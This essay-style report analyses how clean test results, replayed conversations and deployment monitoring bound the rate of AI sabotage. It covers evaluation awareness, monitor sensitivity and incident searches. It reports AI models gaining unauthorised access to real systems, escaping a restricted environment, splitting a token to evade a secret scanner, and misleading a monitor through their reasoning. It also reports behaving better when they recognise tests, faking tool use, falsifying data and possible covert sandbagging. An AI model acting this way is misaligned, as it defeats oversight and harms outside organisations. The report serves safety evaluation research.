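Importance sampling over inputs needs a way to generate inputs that sometimes include the trigger. Splitting needs measurable partial progress toward sabotage, but if a model reacts only to a complete passphrase, an input with half of the passphrase may look no closer to sabotage than one with none of it. Blind search is hopeless if the passphrase is long enough. A billion guesses have about a 1 in 44 trillion chance of finding one made of 16 random letters. For such a model, *q*₁ is practically zero, so a failed search is no evidence of safety, even if the same search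 finds nine out of ten triggers in the reference models.

Direct sampling still works in principle. Three million clean tasks drawn at random from real use rule out a sabotage rate of 1 in a million, whatever triggers the sabotage. But they can't reveal sabotage whose trigger doesn't yet occur in real use, such as a future date. An evaluator who guesses the trigger needs very few trials. If the model believes the date it is given, 29 clean runs set in 2032 rule out sabotage in 10% or more of that year's tasks.

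## Whether a limit measured in a test holds in deployment

The bounds in the previous sections apply to tasks drawn from the same mix as the test. In deployment, people give the model other tasks, and it may behave differently when it can tell that a task is real. Either difference can raise the rate of sabotage above the bound.

### From test tasks to real tasks

Suppose a model sabotages all code that handles payments and nothing else. A test that contains no such code will detect no sabotage, however long the test is. If 20% of real tasks involve payment code, the model's sabotage rate in deployment is 20%. As Kaur points out, a test that detects no sabotage therefore puts no upper limit on the rate in deployment unless the evaluator assumes some link between the test tasks and the real ones.

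One such assumption is that no task is more than *k* times as common in deployment as in the test. Let T(*x*) be the share of test trials that consist of task *x*, D(*x*) its share in deployment, and *h*(*x*) the probability that the model misbehaves on it. Since D(*x*) is at most *k* × T(*x*),

deployment rate = sum of D(*x*) × *h*(*x*) ≤ *k* × sum of T(*x*) × *h*(*x*) = *k* × test rate

After *n* clean trials, the upper bound in deployment is 3*k*/*n* instead of 3/*n*. If *k* is 10, then 10,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.3% instead of 0.03%, and ruling out a given rate takes ten times as many trials. The deployment rate can reach this bound only if all the misbehaviour falls on the tasks that the test under-represents most. An evaluator who knows which tasks those are can lower *k* by adding more of them to the test.

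Some real tasks usually have no counterpart in the test at all. If they make up a share ε of deployment, and *k* covers the rest, then

deployment rate ≤ *k* × test rate + ε

With 10,000 clean runs, *k* = 3 and ε = 1%, the bound is 1.09%. Nearly all of it comes from the untested 1% of tasks, so more runs on the tested tasks would hardly lower it.

The derivation also uses the same *h*(*x*) for the test and for deployment. This is correct only if *x* includes everything that could affect the model's behaviour, such as its tools, the date and any sign that somebody is testing it.

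Evaluators rarely know *k*, but common benchmarks appear to differ a lot from ordinary use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, in both wording and meaning. These similarities are averages, so they can't be converted into *k*, which depends on the most under-represented task. They also cover only ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

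### Replaying past conversations

An evaluator can keep *k* close to 1 by testing on real tasks. OpenAI published a method for this in June 2026, called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of an older model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
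2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use an AI grader to count the known kinds.
4. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They forecast GPT-5.4's rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results. They left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't agreed to share their data, so the forecasts may not hold for those cases.

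Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. About six weeks later, after the release but before looking at the results from real use, they replaced these with forecasts from an improved simulation. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 (92%), and OpenAI's usual test, which consists of deliberately difficult prompts, predicted it in 7 (54%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the simulation's 92% runs from 64% to 99.8%. When Williams and colleagues included the other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, the simulation was right in 84% of cases.

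In five of the 13 cases, only the simulation was right. Three of those five concerned extremist content. No model produced any in response to the difficult prompts, so those prompts couldn't show whether the old or the new model was worse. In real use, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for these forecasts. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

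Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.4's worst was for "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This removed any difference in the mix of conversations, but the largest errors remained. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real software around the model, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. In the terms used above, *k* was a fairly small problem, and most of the large errors arose because *h*(*x*) differed between the simulation and real use.

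A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but no more accurate on average. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11 cases. These cases matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows before release which they will be.

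### The lowest rate that replay can detect

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that handles a billion messages a day would produce 5,000 instances daily.

With 200,000 replayed responses and a perfect grader, the limit of detection is higher, at about 1 in 67,000. These rates are per response. If each task takes 50 responses and a model sabotages a task with just one of them, 1 in 67,000 responses is equivalent to about 1 in 1,300 tasks.

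Finding a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of is harder. For their audit of 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues calculated a limit of about 1 in 35,000. They assumed that the audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. They could be 95% confident of missing none only if the chance of missing each one was below 0.5%. A behaviour that appears 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, and 20 in 700,000 is 1 in 35,000.

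The evidence that the audit would notice a new behaviour comes from calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of that model and found the behaviour. This is a useful positive control because nobody planted the behaviour, but one success in one trial supports only a sensitivity above 5%. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, and GPT-5.1 had no evident reason to hide it from an auditor.

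### Public data and simulated tools

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat, a public collection. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

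*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. Its forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. But errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly concern AI agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains little of the work that agents do, and about two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two messages from the user. Tasks missing from the data are the ε in the earlier formula, and replaying more short chats will not reduce it.

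Agents are also harder to replay because they act on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original task. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the very harm that the evaluator wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to make up the results of the agent's actions. To make these realistic, they gave it:

- the record of the original task
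- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. A judge model saw one real and one simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

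OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later, somewhat less realistic replay of 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge, which was also GPT-5.6 Sol, picked the simulation as the real one 42.6% of the time, as it would if it recognised about 15% of the simulations with certainty and guessed on the rest. If Astra recognised no more than that, and misbehaved only in the runs it didn't recognise, its true rate would be about 1.2 times the measured one. This correction is small, but it could be larger in practice because Astra is more capable than the judge and may recognise more of the simulations.

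### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can break the link between test and deployment even if the tasks are the same. If a model recognises a share *a* of the tests and behaves well in all of those, the visible rate is

*p* × (1 − *a*)

| Share of tests recognised | Clean trials needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound after 10,000 clean trials |
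|---|---|---|
| None | 2,995 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 5,990 | 0.06% |
| 90% | 29,956 | 0.3% |
| 99% | 299,572 | 3% |
| All | No number is enough | No bound |

The share *a* has to come from trials in which the model would otherwise misbehave, because an opportunity for sabotage can make a task look like a test. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 44% of runs of a test about sabotaging safety evaluations, but in no runs of a test about sabotaging mathematics.

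The table compares tests with real use. The first column of figures gives the share of transcripts that GPT-5.2 classified as evaluations when asked. The second gives the share in which GPT-5.2's reasoning during the task explicitly mentioned an alignment evaluation.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as an evaluation when asked | Mentioned unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
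| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests of cheating for a higher score | 100% | 1.2% |

For the scheming tests, the upper bound depends heavily on which column is used. If GPT-5.2 recognised only the tests it mentioned, the bound would rise by a factor of 1.4. If it recognised 99.99% of them and behaved well in each one, the factor would be 10,000. The 99.99% figure comes from separate copies of the model that read a finished transcript and answered a direct question, so it probably overstates how often the model notices a test while working.

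Souly and colleagues separated two causes of models' awareness that they are being evaluated, the task itself and the simulated surroundings. They collected real coding sessions by UK AISI's staff and simulated the same tasks with their test software. They showed models a real and a simulated session and asked which was the evaluation. Most models did no better than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But all three Claude models could distinguish the institute's sabotage scenarios from real sessions. Their explanations often described these scenarios as more sensitive and higher-stakes than ordinary work.

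Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task would not distort the result if real work contained the same tasks, because the model would be suspicious there too. If a model takes a share *a* of test tasks and a share *b* of real tasks to be tests, and behaves well in those, its true sabotage rate is the measured rate multiplied by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*). The two rates are the same when *a* and *b* are equal. But models rarely do such high-stakes research in real use today, so there is little real work to compare the scenarios with.

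Without prompting, Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of these scenarios, or 17.1% when it could write out its reasoning. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5, whose reasoning the testers could not see, never mentioned it.

Newer models mention being evaluated more often. In September 2026, OpenAI published results from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. At a very high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, because Astra showed this awareness and the testing period was short, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

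If the model always mentioned its suspicion that it was being tested, Apollo's figures would need only a modest correction. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If it recognised 41.1% of the 10,000 runs as tests and behaved well in them, its rate in the rest was 0.29% instead of 0.17%. Recognition that never appears in the reasoning is a much greater danger. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 has significant rates of evaluation awareness and doesn't always put it into words.

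Earlier evidence suggests that models can internally represent whether a prompt is a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B. The classifier they chose could distinguish test prompts from real ones, and it labelled between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each of four sets of deception tests as test-like. But a model can hold this information without it affecting what the model does.

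### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that recognises every test may still behave normally. If it changes its behaviour in only a share *c* of the tests it recognises, the visible rate is

*p* × (1 − *a* × *c*)

With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, the test still shows 90% of the true rate. *c* therefore matters as much as *a*, but there is far less evidence about *c*.

OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when a model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. An AI monitor reads the model's reasoning to find such cases. OpenAI acknowledges that this can't establish whether the reasoning caused the behavior, since a model may mention a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Souly and colleagues often saw models say they might be in a test and later carry on as if the work were real.

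Even so, awareness appears to matter. Williams and colleagues had monitors score, from 0 to 100, how strongly GPT-5.2's reasoning about oversight affected its decisions. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 0.05 in simulated deployment and 0.08 in real use. This suggests that the model's behaviour in the scheming tests is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

In Astra's coding tasks, however, the evaluation awareness that appeared in its reasoning doesn't explain why it had fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. If Astra looked safer only because it noticed the tests, removing the runs with signs of awareness should have narrowed the gap between the two models. OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed awareness,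 and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% before. Awareness that didn't appear in the reasoning could still explain the improvement.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in real use. In UK AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra took prohibited actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it correctly believed that no real person would be harmed, the 12% would overstate its rate in real use. UK AISI hasn't determined how much this belief affected Astra's actions.

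The best way to measure *c* is to change what the model believes while keeping the task the same. The replays of the July 2026 incident did something close to this. Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run even when its notes stated that the target was real, so the attack probably didn't depend on a belief that the target was fake. A similar experiment on a model that had behaved well would show whether its good behaviour depended on believing it was in a test.

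### Why more tests of the same kind don't help

The earlier table assumes that the model recognises tests at random. Under that assumption, if the model recognises 90% of tests, the evaluator needs to run only ten times as many. But tests built with the same software tend to share telltale signs, so a model that recognises one may recognise them all.

Take the extreme case, in which an unsafe model either recognises every test of a certain kind, with probability *a*, or recognises none of them. If it always behaves well in tests that it recognises, then

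P(clean result, if the model is unsafe) = *a* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)ⁿ

More trials shrink only the second term, so the probability never falls below *a*. A model that never misbehaves passes every time, so with *a* = 0.9 the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.9. An evaluator who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe would still put the probability that it is unsafe at 47% after a billion clean trials.

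Kaur makes the same point using the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If a model settles on one way of behaving as soon as it infers that it is in a test, all the results depend on that choice, so together they can't contain more information about the model's safety than the choice does. Adding more scenarios, graders or scoring rules to the same recognisable set-up doesn't change this.

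A different kind of test can help if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. Kaur notes that recognition also matters for positive controls, because if the model under test changes its behaviour when it detects an evaluation and the control doesn't, the control will make the evaluation look more sensitive than it is.

### Ordinary misbehaviour and deliberate concealment

There is a strong case for using realistic replay to forecast ordinary misbehaviour. Replay uses the tasks people bring, its typical error is small compared with the uncertainty in most tests for rare events, and GPT-5.2 classified simulated and real conversations as tests about equally often. Evaluators can also check the forecasts against real use after release. The remaining large errors seem to come mostly from the software, which engineers can improve. But past conversations could still be a poor guide if a new tool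 is introduced or people's requests suddenly change.

Replay can sometimes expose a model that conceals its misbehaviour on purpose, although sceptics object that none of these methods can. If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is in a test, and can't tell a replay from real use, it will misbehave in the replay as often as in deployment. The grader must still recognise the misbehaviour.

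Replay does not improve the grader. Williams and colleagues used the same AI grader to make their forecasts and to check them. If that grader missed every case of covert sabotage, the forecast rate and the rate measured after release would both be zero, and the forecast would look perfect. The accuracy of the published forecasts is therefore little evidence about sabotage that graders can't detect.

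Graders of this kind also rely on models' written reasoning, which is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found less incriminating information in Astra's reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using alternating capitals, in 60.9% of moderate-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI concluded that if Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

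OpenAI had more success detecting hidden sabotage when it told Astra to carry it out in simulated company systems. A monitor with access to the model's actions and reasoning caught almost all of it. But OpenAI had set this monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms, so its limit of detection could still be high.

A model might deliberately misbehave only rarely. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that frontier models can take actions at very low rates when instructed to. The 3/*n* bound still holds for such a model if it behaves the same way in deployment as in the test, but a clean result can't distinguish a deliberately low rate from zero.

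## Counting events in real use

A developer can count what a model does in deployment, first among its own staff and then after release, instead of predicting its behavior. The sample can reach millions of tasks. Because these tasks come from real use, the developer doesn't have to correct for differences between testing and deployment, and the count would expose a model that behaves well only in tests.

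The developer doesn't know how much sabotage took place, so it also doesn't know what share of covert acts the monitor (the grader of live work) catches.

Harm may also occur before a monitor flags anything. If a monitor catches each act of sabotage with probability *s*, an average of 1/*s* acts take place up to and including the first one it catches, which is two acts if *s* is 50% and 100 if it is 1%. Even a quick response can be too late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to post its results from a public programming contest only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its restricted environment, then posted the results on the public site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several other contestants had already seen it and used its method.

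### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. Each trial is a trajectory, the full record of one agent's session. According to the trade site SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own red-teaming. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as a model coherently scheming against its developer.

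The table uses 10 million, the low end of "tens of millions", and applies the bound 3/(*n* × *s*) to the highest level. The last column gives the largest number of such cases for which the monitor would have had at least a 5% chance of missing every one.

| Monitor's sensitivity | Upper bound on the rate per trajectory | Cases that could have gone unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 3.3 million | 0 |
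| 50% | 1 in 1.7 million | 4 |
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 | 298 |

The rate helps predict how the same agents will behave in future use. The number of unnoticed cases describes what may already be in OpenAI's code, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. If the monitor's sensitivity were 1%, 298 cases could have gone unnoticed whether it checked 10,000 trajectories or 10 million. A sensitivity that low would be surprising for crude misbehaviour but not for well-hidden sabotage, since even auditors who expected sabotage missed most of the planted flaws.

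These figures also leave out trajectories the monitor never saw. OpenAI put that share at under 0.1% of its internal coding traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups. For 10 million trajectories, 0.1% is 10,000. If all of those contained sabotage, the overall rate would be 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 times the bound in the first row. This is very unlikely unless a model can detect which set-ups have no monitor, in which case it would have good reason to commit sabotage there.

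OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged every interaction that staff had separately reported. This is a weak check on sensitivity, because staff report only what they notice. If staff had reported 20 cases, catching all 20 would support a sensitivity of at least 86%, but only for misbehaviour obvious enough for a busy programmer to notice. Covert sabotage produces few such reports or none, so a monitor could miss all of it and still flag every interaction that staff reported.

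The red-team conversations could be a better check, since OpenAI knows what its testers planted. The calculation requires both the number of attempts the monitor caught and the number it missed.

By July, OpenAI had given some staff a newer model designed to work alone for long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests hadn't captured. In one case, a scanner detected an access token (a kind of password) and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and put them back together when the program ran. The scanner checked only single actions and missed this, but a monitor that read the whole session could have caught it, because the model wrote openly in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner.

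OpenAI paused access and built a monitor of this kind, then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after restoring access. The replays are useful positive controls, but OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so they could be much less sensitive to unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

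### Anthropic's searches of its own records

A developer can also search old records once it knows what to look for. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

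In August, Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found a set the review had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), the model had gained administrator-level access to an outside system and read one person's private information. It had tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the set-up kept it from stopping.

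Anthropic (2026) then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from other tests, training environments and subordinate agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person about 400 working years at five minutes each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

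None of this was covert sabotage. The models were trying to solve the exercises they had been given. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, yet the first review still missed an incident.

The review missed one of the four known incidents because its transcript was not among the records searched. If a search covers a share *c* of all incidents and recognises a share *s* of those, its overall sensitivity is *c* × *s*. The original records contained the other three incidents, so *c* was about 75%, though four incidents is a small sample. Improving the reviewer would have raised only *s*.

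Missing records are also unlikely to be random, because an unusual set-up can escape both the ordinary controls and the search. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar gap that lasted eleven months. It concerned weapons rather than sabotage, but a count of what the filters caught would have been no evidence about those 133 million chats.

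The four rediscovered incidents can serve as positive controls for the wider search. Finding all four suggests that the search detects at least 47% of incidents of that kind. Combining this uncertainty with the chance of missing other incidents gives an upper bound of seven further incidents at 95% confidence. This assumes that the search would find an unknown incident as easily as a known one.

The sensitivity was probably close to zero for sabotage that needs no internet access, such as a subtle error in a training program. The 481 million transcripts therefore provide almost no evidence about how often such sabotage happens.

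The result also depends on where Anthropic set the severity threshold. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases that Anthropic considers significantly less severe and says had minimal real-world impact. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

### Incidents per real opportunity

The six runs in the first review give a rate of 1 in 23,500. The wider search brought the total to seven runs in 481 million, or 1 in 69 million. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, most of which offered no opportunity for such an attack, and not because the models behaved more safely.

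Suppose that in 100 of the 141,006 runs, the model had an open connection and couldn't reach its intended target. The six attacks would then be 6% of the real opportunities.

A test in which every run had internet access gives an idea of how large the difference can be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of UK AISI's 43 runs. That is 21% (95% confidence interval 10% to 36%, if the runs were independent), almost 5,000 times the rate of 1 in 23,500. The 21% rate can't be applied directly to Anthropic's earlier tests, in which several models were told they had no internet access.

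After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulation of an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that its automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour, and says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in deployment.

The same problem affects a clean record. If a perfect monitor finds no sabotage in 10 million sessions, the upper bound on the sabotage rate is 1 in 3.3 million sessions. But if only 1,000 of those sessions gave the model anything worth sabotaging, the bound for such sessions is 0.3%. A developer who later uses the model mainly for sensitive work should rely on the second figure.

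### Estimating what a monitor misses

One way to estimate a live monitor's sensitivity is to insert positive controls into real work. This also tests whether the records reach the monitor and whether people act on its flags.

Another way to estimate a monitor's sensitivity is to run it on real incidents that it didn't help to find. Anthropic did this with its offline monitor, an AI system that reads transcripts afterwards, mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage. The monitor would have caught the incidents involving Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model, but probably not the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. Catching two of three incidents is compatible with any sensitivity from 9% to 99%.

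The monitor missed the activity because Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would still be a poor solution, because the internal research model's incident was probably detectable only because that model identified the harm in its reasoning. Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it would be safer.

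Reviewers can also read a random sample of the records that the monitor passed. This requires no planted cases, but it is a poor way to find rare events. Someone who reads 50 sessions a week reads 2,600 in a year. If all are clean and the reader misses nothing, the upper bound is about 1 in 870. Among 10 million sessions, that would allow for about 11,500 missed cases.

The sample is more useful if reviewers draw more of it from suspicious or high-stakes work. If half of all missed cases were in the 1% of sessions with the highest suspicion scores, a session from that group would be 50 times as likely as an average one to contain a missed case. Reviewers would still need a separate sample from the other 99%.

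### Comparing two monitors

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With two monitors, a case that both flag is like a marked fish caught again.

Suppose monitor A finds 30 confirmed cases of misbehaviour, monitor B finds 20, and 12 of these are the same.

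| | B flags it | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **A flags it** | 12 | 18 |
| **A misses it** | 8 | Unknown |

A caught 12 of B's 20 cases, so its estimated sensitivity is 60%. If A also caught 60% of all cases, its 30 cases imply a total of 50. In general,

estimated total = (cases found by A × cases found by B) / cases found by both

The monitors found 38 different cases between them, so they missed about 12 of an estimated 50. The standard error of the total is about 6. Reviewers have to confirm the flags first, because false alarms raised by only one monitor would make the estimate too high.

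The calculation assumes that the monitors' misses are independent, meaning that a case A misses is no harder for B to catch than any other. This is often false. When the same cases tend to be hard for both monitors, the estimated total is too low. For example, if there were another 5,000 acts of covert sabotage that neither monitor could recognise, the table would be the same and the estimate would still be 50.

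Staff reports have this weakness when used as a second monitor. Because OpenAI's monitor flagged every reported case, the formula would put its sensitivity at 100% and the number of missed cases at zero. Two AI monitors that read the model's reasoning could also make the same mistake, as the Mythos 5 incident suggests. A better pair would use different evidence, such as a monitor that reads transcripts and a program that checks network logs.

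Capture-recapture also needs cases to count. If neither monitor has found covert sabotage, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A developer can apply the method to milder, more common misbehaviour, but would then have to assume that the monitors detect sabotage just as well.

### Operating history in risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports have used operating history in different ways. The pilot report covered Claude Opus 4, which was already in public use, but Anthropic (2025) left out most post-release evidence so that the analysis would be easy to apply to later models.

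Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 used earlier models' track records to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was safe. Those models had been used widely, including for high-stakes work, and Anthropic had seen none of the warning signs it would have expected if any of them had been coherently pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 similar enough to them in training and ability for this to count as evidence about the new model.

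Anthropic acknowledged that the argument wouldn't work for every future model. Someone could tamper with a new model's training. A model could also decide that it can't risk getting caught, and so do nothing, or act only in ways that go unnoticed for months. Anthropic thought this very unlikely without earlier failures that would have given warning.

METR was less convinced that the two models were similar enough. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a companion report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment tests, which the model might have recognised as tests and which had missed some mild misbehaviour. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

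How much those weeks without a noticeable incident should count as evidence of safety depends on how likely a dangerous model would have been to cause one. If the chance was 90%, and a safe model would almost never cause one, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a tenth of what they were. If the chance was 20%, they fall by only a fifth. The chance would probably be closer to 90% for a reckless model and closer to 20% for a patient saboteur.

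The January incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 happened before METR wrote its review, but nobody knew about it yet. METR's statement was still correct, because the incident took place in a test rather than in public use. But Anthropic took about seven months to find a serious break-in, and victims of such attacks can't be relied on to report them. The other incidents affected three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by its first report, and neither had noticed anything.

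In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In a later system card, Anthropic attributes this to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 still includes the argument from earlier models, but its first claim is now that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

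The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic would notice if its models were badly misaligned, since it failed to notice that they had internet access. Mowshowitz overstates the case by treating all 141,006 runs as having open access, when access was merely possible in those runs. But the objection holds for the few runs that led to attacks, because the earliest of the first three incidents happened in April and Anthropic didn't find it until late July.

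Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the report alone, so they couldn't check the underlying transcripts. METR has wide access to transcripts and staff in its separate investigation of the cybersecurity incidents.

### When a clean history counts against rare sabotage

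A clean history is strong evidence only if the model had many real opportunities for sabotage, the records covered them, and the monitor would probably have recognised sabotage. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR recommended expanding the monitoring of Anthropic's coding agents from 10% of use to nearly 100%. If the monitored 10% is a random sample, this would lower the upper bound on the sabotage rate about as much as having ten times as much operating history. METR also recommended red-teaming the monitor, which would help show how sensitive it is.

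Sabotage also takes time to come to light. Suppose nobody reads the transcripts, and the developer learns of sabotage only when something breaks, on average three months later. If a model sabotages work at a steady rate and the delays follow an exponential distribution, only about 21% of the sabotage from its first six weeks will have surfaced by the end of those six weeks. A security hole meant for use years later wouldn't have surfaced at all. Reading transcripts shortens the delay only for sabotage that the reader can recognise.

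Finally, the history has to come from a similar model doing similar work. Ten million clean sessions in which people checked every change are weak evidence about how a model will behave when it can change important systems without review. A new model, or an old one with new permissions, needs its own history.

It also helps if the developer states in advance how often misbehaviour would have to occur to count as evidence of dangerous goals. METR criticised Anthropic for not giving even a rough threshold. With one, the developer could calculate how many monitored sessions it needs, and outsiders could tell whether a few weeks without an incident were enough.
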